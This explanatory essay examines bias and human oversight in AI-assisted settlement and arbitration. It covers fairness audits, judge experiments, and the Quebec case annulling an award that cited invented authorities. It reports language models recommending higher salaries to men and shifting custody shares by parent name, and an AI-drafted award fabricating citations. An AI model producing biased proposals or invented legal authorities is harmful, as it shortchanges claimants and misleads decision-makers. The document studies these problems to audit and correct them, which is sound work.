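PropertyCasualty360 (2022) reports that when a manager dies in an accident, the estimated loss of future earnings is $2,069,865 for a white man and $1,666,297 for a Black man, so the white man's family would get 24% more. The gap arises because the tables used for the estimates assume that the Black manager would have lived and worked for fewer years.

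The argument for the tables is that compensation should replace what the victim would have earned, and that group averages improve the estimate. But an average may be badly wrong for a particular manager, and using it for a child assumes that today's inequalities will last for the child's whole career. The tables also make it cheaper to harm some people than others. A company deciding where to put a hazardous plant would expect to pay less compensation in a Black neighborhood. Avraham (2015), in *Is Race and Sex Based Targeting Efficient*, notes that putting the plant there would be efficient under traditional economic analysis of law, a conclusion that he thinks would embarrass many of its practitioners.

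The tables summarize the whole population's work and lifespans, so they aren't learned from past disputes. People decide to separate them by race and sex. Once courts use the tables to set awards, those awards become part of the case history. A model trained on them could then reproduce part of the gap through proxies, even if the developer removed race and sex from the data.

### Regulators' findings on Colossus

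Allstate's Colossus software combined human-written severity rules with dollar values from past settlements. Regulators found no institutional underpayment, but the agreement attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance order includes no comparison of payments by race, sex or income, so the finding doesn't show whether some groups got less than others.

The updating procedure could have preserved such a difference. Allstate had 119 regions, each with its own values, and it generally split a state into separate regions where payments for similar claims differed by more than 10%. In the postcode example, the average settlement is 14% higher in North than in South, so this rule would separate them if they were large enough to be regions. Each update would then treat the lower payments in South as correct for that region.

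The agreement's filters would not have removed a moderate bias either. Staff first exclude several types of claim, such as those with no payment, a claimant partly at fault or a payment at the policy limit. They then review payments at least 50% above or below the software's value and remove those that reflect factors the software doesn't consider. Payments to a group that consistently received 20% less, like group B, would not reach that threshold and would stay in the data.

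A New York official told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that the program had been a "black box to regulators". ProgramBusiness reported that examiners also found "too much subjectivity" in the choice of past claims. Allstate agreed to tell claimants that it might use the software and to pay $10 million, mostly for training regulators to examine such programs. Claimants who receive that notice still can't tell whether people in another region get more for the same injury.

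| Case | What people decided | What came from data |
|---|---|---|
| Football settlement | The cutoffs and the advice to adjust for race | Scores of reference populations, not past claims |
| Earnings tables | Whether to separate people by race and sex | Wages and lifespans in the population, not past claims |
| Colossus | About 10,000 rules for severity, and which claims to use in updates | Dollar values from past settlements |

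### What tests of language models have found

A language model can bring biases from its general training to a dispute, even if the developer's own case history is fair. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models to advise job candidates on negotiating an offer. The candidates had the same qualifications, and only their first names and pronouns indicated gender. Over 80,000 queries, every model recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

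The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate could negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although the prompts mentioned no children or preferences. In a dispute over a dismissal, an agent with the same tendency might seek money for a man and flexible hours for a woman. An audit that compared only dollar amounts could miss this.

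*RupeeBias* (2026) tested nine models on pay and prices in India's technology sector, using prompts that stated each person's identity outright. Salary estimates, counter-offers and other figures differed by 20.2% on average between prompts that were identical except for the stated identity. To interpret this figure, we also need to know how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

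In a test closer to a legal dispute, Harašta and colleagues described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should divide the children's time. One parent had a problem, such as heavy drinking, violence or moving the children to another city without consent. The parents were called Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. The table shows the average share of time for the parent with the problem.

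| Model | Adam | Parent1 (same role as Adam) | Eve | Parent2 (same role as Eve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 27% | 33% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 39% | 41% | 42% |

Comparing each name with its neutral label is fairer than comparing Adam directly with Eve, because in both versions the second parent had taken parental leave and earned less. On that measure, the name Eve added about 14 points with Claude Haiku and less than four with the other models, including Llama, where it made almost no difference.

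Even the Claude result needs caution. When the parent with the problem had repeatedly hurt the children, the model gave Eve 67% of the parenting time on average, but gave Parent2 only 3%. Eve's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 points, possibly because the program sometimes recorded the other parent's share. Nobody can check this because the researchers generally didn't keep the models' full answers. They also ran no significance tests and call their results preliminary.

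A user's writing style can also affect a model's answers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 was more likely to give advantageous legal information to women and non-binary people than to men.

Other recent audits found little or no evidence of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) also found no reliable difference in pain ratings across 24 model configurations, and the small differences within single models favored Black patients.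 However, some of its data on opioid decisions couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

These findings can all be correct, because the studies used different models and gave them different tasks. Born and colleagues asked for advice without giving the candidates' preferences, which left more room for assumptions about what men and women want than rating a detailed application does. None of the studies tested settlement offers for a damages claim, so neither the alarming results nor the reassuring ones can replace a dispute service's own audit.

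### Running an audit

An auditor first has to decide what counts as fair. Three common measures can conflict:

- **Equal averages.** Both groups receive the same average proposal. This would underpay a group that brings only strong claims.
- **Equal errors against past settlements.** The forecasts are equally close to what each group was paid. In the postcode example, a model could meet this standard by reproducing the $12,000 gap.
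- **Equal proposals for equally strong claims.** This is usually what people mean by fairness in a settlement, but it requires an independent estimate of how strong each claim is.

To get that estimate, the service can ask experienced arbitrators to value a random sample of closed files, and it should first remove the names, addresses and settlement amounts. The arbitrators may be biased themselves and may guess a claimant's group from other details, so at least two should value each file independently. They should also value lost earnings separately from the rest of the claim, so that unequal pay isn't confused with the strength of the evidence.

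The auditor then looks for matched cases, which are real disputes with the same type of defect, amount, evidence and stage but claimants from different groups. A similar method has long been used to enforce American housing law. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes pairs of testers who have similar backgrounds and needs but differ in a trait such as race. They check whether real estate agents recommend the same homes to both. Matching can't account for facts that nobody recorded, such as a weak witness.

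In the next test, the auditor changes one detail in a file and runs the model again. The result depends on which detail the auditor changes. Changing only the claimant's name shows no gap in the postcode model, because the name is not one of its inputs. Changing the postcode from North to South lowers the forecast by $7,200. Comparing the real claimants in each group gives a gap of $4,320. All three results are correct, but a vendor could report only the first and call the model unbiased. The auditor should therefore change names, addresses, first languages and writing styles, separately and together.

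Several precautions make these tests more reliable:

- **Use many names for each group.** In the pain study, one apparent pattern came from a single name.
- **Run unchanged files again.** A gap of $500 means little if the same file produces figures $2,000 apart.
- **Hide the purpose of the test.** *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people seeking aid. When the people clearly differed only by race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When their circumstances varied too, it did so only 2% of the time, and average gaps of $121 by race and $102 by gender appeared.
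- **Vary the order.** Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured.
- **Check that the groups have the same files.** In one of their side tests, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower after a change in wording. The difference shrank to 0.01 once the comparison used the same applications for every group.
- **Plant a known bias.** The auditor can lower some proposals by a fixed amount and see whether the audit detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit reliably detected planted gaps of 0.25 ranking positions or more, but not gaps of 0.05 or 0.10.

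The auditor should report a confidence interval along with the gap. Suppose the average difference across 100 matched pairs is $4,320, with a standard deviation of $15,000. The standard error is $1,500, so the 95% interval runs from about $1,400 to $7,300. With 25 pairs, it would run from about −$1,600 to $10,200, which is consistent with either no gap or a very large one. Running each file 100 times would reduce the random variation in the model's answers, but the sample size would still be 25 disputes.

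Testing many characteristics also produces false alarms. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varied many details about the parties, judges and courts. Rulings by Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, appeared to depend on, among other things, whether the court broadcast the hearing online. That should not affect a ruling, but an auditor who finds such an effect among dozens of tests should repeat the test on new cases before relying on the result.

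Many services don't record race or ethnicity. Auditors sometimes estimate it from a person's surname and neighborhood, but this introduces errors related to wealth. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) found that a standard method was much more likely to misclassify Black voters in North Carolina if they lived in richer areas. If richer claimants also get better settlements, these errors could make the measured gap between groups too large or too small. Asking a sample of claimants to volunteer their race or ethnicity would help check the estimates, although those who answer may not be typical.

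### Remedies and their costs

Here is how five approaches would change the postcode model's proposals.

| Approach | North | South | Gap between groups | Average proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no change | $57,600 | $50,400 | $4,320 | $54,000 |
| Remove the postcode | $54,000 | $54,000 | $0 | $54,000 |
| Train with a constraint | $55,800 | $52,200 | $2,160 | $54,000 |
| Set a minimum of $52,000 | $57,600 | $52,000 | $3,360 | $54,800 |
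| Correct the targets to $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

**Removing an input** is easy, and in this example it closes the gap. But other inputs may carry the same information, and the postcode may have had a legitimate use. If builders charge more in North, the developer could replace the postcode with a measure of local building costs. Removing the postcode also doesn't correct the overall level of settlements. If every claim is worth $60,000, all claimants now get $6,000 too little.

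**Training with a constraint** makes the model balance accuracy against the gap. For example, the developer can minimize

*E* + *μG*²,

where *E* is the average squared error against past settlements, *G* is the gap between the groups' average forecasts and *μ* determines how much the gap matters. In this example, setting *μ* to about 0.7 halves the gap, while the typical error rises only from $4,800 to about $5,130. The developer needs to know the claimants' groups during training but not when making a proposal. The drawback is that the formula is satisfied just as well by lowering one group's figures as by raising the other's. Everyone in North loses $1,800, including the members of group B who live there.

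**A minimum offer** applies to everyone, so it requires no information about groups. In the roof dispute, a sensible minimum would be the $45,000 the owner could expect from a hearing after costs. A minimum most helps the people with the least bargaining power, whatever their group. But it leaves much of the gap in place, and an insurer may start to treat it as the standard offer. It also has to come from an independent estimate of the claim's value, because a minimum calculated from past settlements would inherit their bias.

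**Correcting the targets** is the only one of these remedies that addresses the cause. The developer replaces biased settlements with the arbitrators' independent valuations, or recalculates past awards under a fair formula, as the football program did when it rescored the tests. This requires expert time and the original evidence. It also costs defendants money. In the example, the average proposal rises by $6,000, or $6 million over 1,000 claims, so they will want strong evidence that the new valuations are right.

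With earnings tables, correcting the target means choosing a new level. A single table for all managers would give the two families in the earlier example the same amount, somewhere between the two figures, so the white manager's family would get less than it does now. Using the higher figure for everyone would avoid this reduction, but defendants would pay more.

The law may limit all of these choices. The football players argued in their brief that formulas that explicitly classify people by race violate a federal statute that gives Black people the same rights under contracts as White people. The parties changed the program by agreement, so the case doesn't show how far that argument extends. A defendant could make a similar argument against a system that added $12,000 to an offer because the claimant belonged to group B. Using group data only for audits and for choosing inputs and targets,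 then applying the same formula to every claimant, is probably safer. A constraint is harder to classify, because group data affects the training but not the individual offer. Privacy law may also restrict collecting that data.

Systems that draft awards have less freedom than systems that propose settlements, because parties can agree to almost any figure but an arbitrator has to apply the governing law on damages. If that law permits earnings tables separated by race or sex, a developer can't overrule it. The draft can show the award with and without the separate tables, along with the difference in dollars, and leave the legal choice to the arbitrator.

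## How people respond to an outcome proposed by a machine

A machine's draft award can influence an arbitrator's decision even when the arbitrator is free to change it. Suppose the draft orders the roofing contractor to pay the full $100,000, but the program has missed a contract clause that makes the owner responsible for the drains. An arbitrator who signs the draft without looking for such a clause shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. An arbitrator who distrusts algorithms may make the opposite mistake and reject a sound draft because a program wrote it.

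Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward a number they have seen, even when they know it is uninformative. A mediator who would have suggested $60,000 might suggest $68,000 after seeing the system propose $80,000. Many reviewers also accept most proposals and change a few, and whether that helps depends on which ones they change.

These responses are easy to confuse, because moving toward the $80,000 may be sensible if it comes from a good model. An experimenter has to use a number that has no bearing on the case to detect anchoring, and a proposal known to be wrong to detect automation bias.

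### Experiments with judges, arbitrators and law students

The most detailed recent experiment concerns default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant never responds to a claim. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and court lawyers spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

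The team then built an assistant that marks each of seven legal requirements as satisfied or not and quotes the passages that support its answer. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
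|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven | 88% | 93% | 94% |

Most of the gain came from the assistant. The students added about one point to its average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. The benefit of the assistant's good advice outweighed the harm from this automation bias.

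The result is less certain for the most serious defects, because only 11 of the reviews involved one that should have blocked the judgment. Unassisted students rejected 73% of these and assisted students 82%, a difference of one case. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, and court staff with four minutes might check the assistant less carefully. However, court staff have more experience and more room to improve, since the court had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, six of which had serious defects.

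A much larger experiment gave judges a general assistant instead of a recommendation for each case. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received JudgeGPT, a language model that draws on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. Training in the tool made judges use it about four times as much. The study estimates that a district with typical exposure to judges trained in the tool resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, while appeals fell slightly.

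Appeals are a weak measure of quality, because a losing party may not appeal if it lacks money or if a wrong judgment is well written. The chat logs are more directly worrying. According to the news report *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), judges handed over a substantial part of their work in about a fifth of the prompts, for example by asking for the best decision or the legal reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how often they adopted the answers.

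Evidence on anchoring is older and doesn't involve AI. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*, a summary of earlier experiments, describes one in which information from a settlement conference raised the compensation judges awarded by 172%, even though researchers had reminded them to ignore it. In two other experiments, mentioning a legal cap on damages raised awards for minor claims by 48% and 250%.

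The size of the effect varies so much that these percentages cannot be used to predict how a machine's figure would influence an arbitrator. They do suggest that telling arbitrators to disregard a figure they have already seen is poor protection. Arbitrators are unlikely to be immune to the effect. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* (Franck, 2017) found that international arbitrators often decide intuitively rather than with full deliberation, though they performed at least as well as national judges.

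### How parties respond to a forecast

The parties can also respond in ways the developer didn't intend. In a field experiment at Mexico's largest labor court, Sadka (2018) gave the parties personalized predictions of how their ongoing cases would end. The settlement rate doubled and cases ended sooner, but only when the worker was there to receive the prediction. Telling the worker's lawyer was not enough, which suggests that some lawyers did not pass the information on or had reasons of their own to continue. Most workers seem to have been better off, judging by the value of their payments and their ability to pay bills.

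A forecast for one side can have the opposite effect. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied trading games in which people could consult an AI adviser. Those who consulted it accepted 40.3% of the offers they received, compared with 49.8% for those who could have but didn't. People chose whether to consult the adviser, so the gap may exist only because choosier traders were more likely to want advice. The difference was not significant when the AI acted as a coach or traded on the person's behalf.

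Parties may also follow a machine's suggestion about the terms of a deal. In the online sales dispute that Hale and Gratch studied, AI mediators suggested trade-offs about five times as often as novice human mediators did. When the two sides' priorities left plenty of room for such trades, sellers earned more points with the AI, presumably because they acted on its suggestions.

### What happened in criminal courts

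Most of what researchers know about judges and algorithmic advice comes from American criminal courts, where simple formulas have long scored a defendant's risk of committing another crime or missing a hearing. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) analyzed a randomized trial in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate.

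*Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the trial had a sample of 1,891 and that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. The 70% figure doesn't measure the recommendation's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision without reading it. The review finds little sign of over-reliance in courts, and one study found that the influence of recommendations declined over time.

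These results show that people don't always defer to machines, but they may not carry over to settlements. A bail judge decides alone, whereas a settlement needs the consent of two parties who may trust the program to different degrees. Judges can accept or reject a recommendation to release someone, but negotiators can move part of the way toward a dollar figure, which leaves more room for anchoring. An insurer's staff see hundreds of proposals and can learn when the program is unreliable, while the warehouse owner sees only one. A draft award also comes with a fluent written argument, which the old risk scores lacked.

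### When a human reviewer makes results worse

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Services that add a human reviewer usually do so to reduce over-reliance, but this can easily increase under-reliance.

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 awards, each naming one of two possible winners, and 800 of them are right. Changing the winner in a draft corrects it if it was wrong and otherwise introduces an error.

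| Reviewer | Drafts overridden | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Overrides at random | 300 | 60 | 240 | 620 |
| Overrides wrong and right drafts at rates of 40% and 10% | 160 | 80 | 80 | 800 |
| Overrides wrong and right drafts at rates of 90% and 15% | 300 | 180 | 120 | 860 |

The random reviewer and the best reviewer both override 30% of the drafts, the same share as in the bail trial, yet their results differ by 240 awards. An override rate therefore doesn't show whether review works. The reviewer in the third row catches 80 errors but introduces 80 others, so an annual report that counted only the errors caught would make the review look more effective than it was.

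In general, if a fraction *a* of the drafts are right, review improves accuracy only when

(share of wrong drafts overridden) / (share of right drafts overridden) > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The required ratio is 4 when 80% of the drafts are accurate, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Better drafts make the reviewer's job harder, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct drafts to spoil. The Los Angeles students may have had this problem when they compared the amount requested with the complaint. The assistant was right 93% of the time on its own and 91% of the time after the students reviewed its answers.

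Some people do override algorithms well. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants facing aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that predicted little about their behavior before trial. The successful judges apparently made better choices about which extra facts to use. In the roof dispute, the drainage clause is a relevant reason for an arbitrator to depart from the draft, but the owner's apparent nervousness probably isn't.

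### Overrides that widen group differences

Reviewers can also reintroduce a bias that the developer removed from the model. Suppose a model proposes $60,000 for every claimant in two groups with equally strong claims. Reviewers add $10,000 to 30% of the proposals for group A but to only 10% of those for group B. The averages become $63,000 and $61,000, so review has created a $2,000 gap that an audit of the model alone would miss.

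There is some evidence from criminal sentencing that judges' responses to an algorithm's advice depend partly on who the defendant is. A study by Stevenson and Doleac, which *Man and machine* summarizes, found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a similar pattern in more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Judges using risk scores imposed markedly less jail time, but they appeared to apply the scores less favorably to Black offenders.

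These studies can't fully rule out that judges were responding to facts missing from the data. The randomized bail trial found no effect on accuracy for any race or gender, so a widening gap isn't inevitable. But a dispute service that measures bias in its model's proposals should measure it again in the final outcomes.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Other studies they cite had better results with explanations that point to evidence, such as a quotation from the contract that the reviewer can look up. Their own assistant shows such quotations, but every student who used it saw them, so the experiment can't show how much difference the quotations made.

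Quotations help a reviewer check what the program found, but they don't show what it missed. An arbitrator could confirm every quotation in the draft roof award and never see the drainage clause.

The type of help a machine gives also affects how quickly people review a case. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. Highlighting relevant text cut review time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while a short AI summary on its own improved neither speed nor quality.

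Confidence scores could help a reviewer choose which drafts to check first, if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Chatbots' own ratings often don't meet this condition. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* asked several chatbots about Indian contract law and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The rate of wrong answers with a confidence of 9 or more was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1, so its ratings would have been almost no help to a reviewer looking for errors. A probability that has passed a calibration test on past disputes is a better guide, but a reviewer may still assume that a draft scored at 80% is right.

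Another proposal is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the machine's. This should prevent them from anchoring on the machine's figure, and it leaves a record of what the machine changed. But people may then become attached to their first answer. *Man and machine* mentions a laboratory study of predictions about reoffending in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This reluctance protects people from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice.

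Deciding before seeing the assistant's answers also takes time. The Los Angeles figures imply that students needed about 5.8 minutes to check the seven requirements without the assistant and 4.3 minutes with it. If they had to finish their own review first, the time saving would disappear. The accuracy gain might remain, but nobody has shown that for default judgments. One compromise is to have reviewers decide first only on large or disputed claims and a random sample of the rest.

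The case for a forced pause, which stops a reviewer from approving a draft for a minute or so, is weaker. The experiments with judges and law students did not test one. Rushed reviewers probably need more time, since four minutes for more than a dozen requirements leaves under 20 seconds for each, but a pause does not ensure that they use the time to check the draft. At 30,000 requests a year, a one-minute pause would take up 500 hours that staff at the Los Angeles court could spend reading the riskiest files.

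The evidence for training is stronger than the evidence for a pause. In Pakistan, training led judges to use AI more for tasks such as summarizing and improving text, and less for open legal questions whose answers are hard to check. It also lowered the share of prompts that inappropriately delegated the judge's work. Both changes leave fewer opportunities for mistakes to go unnoticed, but neither proves that the judgments became more accurate.

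### What parties consider fair

People can think a process was unfair even when the decision was correct, or fair when the decision was wrong. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, the difference disappeared overall, although among Black liberals it only shrank.

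Human review had this effect even when the reviewer did very little. A service could therefore gain the parties' approval by having someone glance at each draft for a few seconds. The study calls this risk "human-washing", because nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate. Parties' fairness ratings are worth collecting, but a service can't use them to check whether its reviewers are doing anything.

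ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports research from University College Dublin in which explaining how the AI worked increased people's trust in rulings that went against them and made them less inclined to appeal. This is a benefit if the ruling is right, but if it is wrong, the explanation has discouraged the person most likely to get it corrected.

White & Case (2025) collected 2,402 questionnaires for its 2025 International Arbitration Survey, and 51% of respondents named the risk of errors and bias as the main obstacle to using AI. Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* describes a survey in which 13% of arbitrators used AI tools and 25% of respondents were at least conditionally open to them.

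The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026) describes a survey conducted with the legal research company Jus Mundi. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI reported significantly more trust in it than those who don't. This could be because using AI creates trust, as the title suggests, or because people who already trusted AI were more willing to use it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or give a random half of them access. Both organizations sell AI products to the legal profession.

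Even if experience creates trust, the trust may not be deserved. A user who never learns about a system's mistakes has no reason to trust it less. Arbitrators rarely find out that an award was wrong, and parties who settle never see the ruling they gave up. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people whose weaker agents got them worse prices rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs.

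A more informative survey would ask professionals to rate their trust in each of 100 draft awards, then have independent arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing the drafts. If the professionals rated the drafts 8 out of 10 on average whether or not they matched the arbitrators' decisions, their trust would not indicate a draft's quality. An average of 8 for the drafts that matched and 4 for those that didn't would be good evidence that professionals can recognize a bad draft.

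## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

The parties to an arbitration agreed to a decision by a particular arbitrator, so if that arbitrator signs a machine's draft without checking it, a court may annul the award even if the result was defensible. A mediator who suggests a figure, or an insurer who consults a forecast in private, has different duties because neither can impose an outcome.

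### The Quebec award with invented authorities

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) appears to be the first court decision to annul an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. Osman, a company that provides residential care for adults, had asked a Montreal health authority to pay it for a period before its first resident arrived. The authority gave its final refusal on November 3, 2021. The contract then gave Osman 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such companies, sent one on August 1, 2024, nearly three years later. The claim was worth an estimated 1,225,000 Canadian dollars.

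The authority argued that the notice was too late. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator agreed and dismissed the claim on August 8, 2025, without considering whether the authority owed Osman anything.

The arbitrator's legal analysis cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases. A legal publisher confirmed that the earlier award did not exist. He had cited it to show that a contract could set a 30-day time limit. A real decision with a similar reference number enforced a 30-day limit, but that limit came from Quebec's Labour Code rather than a contract.

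Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. They had withdrawn a third, that the arbitrator had denied them a proper hearing. They argued first that the award was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law doesn't let a contract change the three-year limit for bringing such a claim. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this because a court asked to annul an award can't correct the arbitrator's legal errors, and because a duty to give notice is different from a time limit for suing. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a similar 120-day notice clause against a building contractor.

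Their other argument was that the arbitrator had broken the agreed procedure by delegating part of his decision to AI. The authority replied that Quebec's list of grounds for annulment doesn't mention AI, and that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used it. Sheehan agreed that AI isn't on the list but said this didn't settle the question. He also didn't need an expert, because a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, and the invented legal authorities were enough to show that the arbitrator had used AI.

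Sheehan gave several reasons why an arbitrator may not delegate the decision. Parties choose an arbitrator, in this case from a list of ten names, for that person's experience and integrity, so they can expect that person to decide. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people who try to justify a first impression sometimes discover that it was wrong. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations confidential, so that the award reflects only their own opinion. Research assistants, clerks and translators can help, and arbitrators can consult colleagues, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons.

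A breach of procedure justifies annulment only if it is significant. The court considers whether the breach undermined the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. Here, the invented authorities were the only ones supporting the arbitrator's own analysis, since the others appeared only in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome" (unofficial English translation) and that a closer check might have changed his mind. On April 22, 2026, Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

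Osman therefore won a new arbitration, but not the money it claimed. The new arbitrator could again find that the notice was too late and cite the real Court of Appeal decision. But that result wasn't inevitable, because a different arbitrator had reached the opposite conclusion in a dispute that raised the same issue.

Invented citations do not necessarily show that an arbitrator delegated the decision. He might have made up his own mind and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it. Sheehan would presumably answer that finding and testing the reasons is part of the decision. That argument is persuasive when every authority cited is false, but less so when one invented case appears among ten real ones.

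### A draft with no visible errors

Suppose the arbitrator in the roof dispute takes two minutes to sign the AI draft that missed the drainage clause, and every citation in it is real. On Sheehan's reasoning, this arbitrator has delegated the decision just as much as the one in Quebec. The contractor would have trouble proving it, because the deliberations are confidential and the award has no invented cases to serve as evidence. Pointing to the overlooked clause wouldn't help either, since courts generally can't annul an award just because the arbitrator misread a contract.

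The Quebec judgment leaves this situation open. Sheehan wrote that an award with wrong references, or one that an arbitrator drafted with AI, would not always be set aside, for example if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that a court may uphold an award if the breach couldn't reasonably have affected the outcome.

Commentators also differ on what the arbitrator did wrong. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* reads the case as setting a clear standard that AI may assist the decision-maker but never replace them. The two-minute review would fail that standard. Wolters Kluwer's article puts more weight on the failure to check the authorities. It argues that if the arbitrator had verified them, drafting with AI would not by itself have justified annulment, and on that view the roof award might survive.

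As drafting systems get better at citing real cases, parties will lose the kind of evidence that decided the Quebec case, even if arbitrators check no more carefully. A party who wants proof of a real review will have to ask, before the arbitration begins, for a record of it to be kept.

Courts outside Quebec could adopt the same reasoning. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, the Quebec rule closely matches those in the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce each other's arbitration awards, and the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national arbitration statutes. Most courts that apply the convention's version look for a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the result. They would be asking much the same question as the Quebec trial court, though they don't have to follow its decision.

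### LaPaglia v. Valve

An American consumer had made a similar complaint a year earlier. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia (2025) asked a federal court in California to annul an award in favor of Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam. In the arbitration, he had claimed that Valve's monopoly made him pay too much for games. He argued to the court that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI, combined his claim with those of 22 other people without his consent, and refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share.

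The evidence of outsourcing was circumstantial. The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year, just before a planned trip to the Galápagos Islands. LaPaglia's side said the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club. The award also contained facts that neither party had put in evidence, such as the gaming platform Roblox's success with horror elements. A law clerk gave ChatGPT that passage and got the response that AI had probably written it.

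This is much weaker evidence than five authorities that don't exist. A chatbot can't reliably tell who wrote a passage. The petition also called the Roblox remark untrue, although users have made many horror games on the platform. If the arbitrator relied on facts outside the record, the parties had no chance to answer them, which is a problem whether he found them with AI or a search engine.

Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for submitting AI-fabricated citations. It added that LaPaglia's petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that didn't contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) traced the quotation to an annotation printed with the case.

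On December 9, 2025, the judge dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that mattered. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't on its own give federal courts the power to hear such petitions, and that a Supreme Court precedent prevented the judge from relying on the federal antitrust claims in the arbitration to establish jurisdiction. The dispute also involved too little money for a federal case between citizens of different states, which requires more than $75,000. The dismissal left the award in place, and Law360's coverage in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) ends with it.

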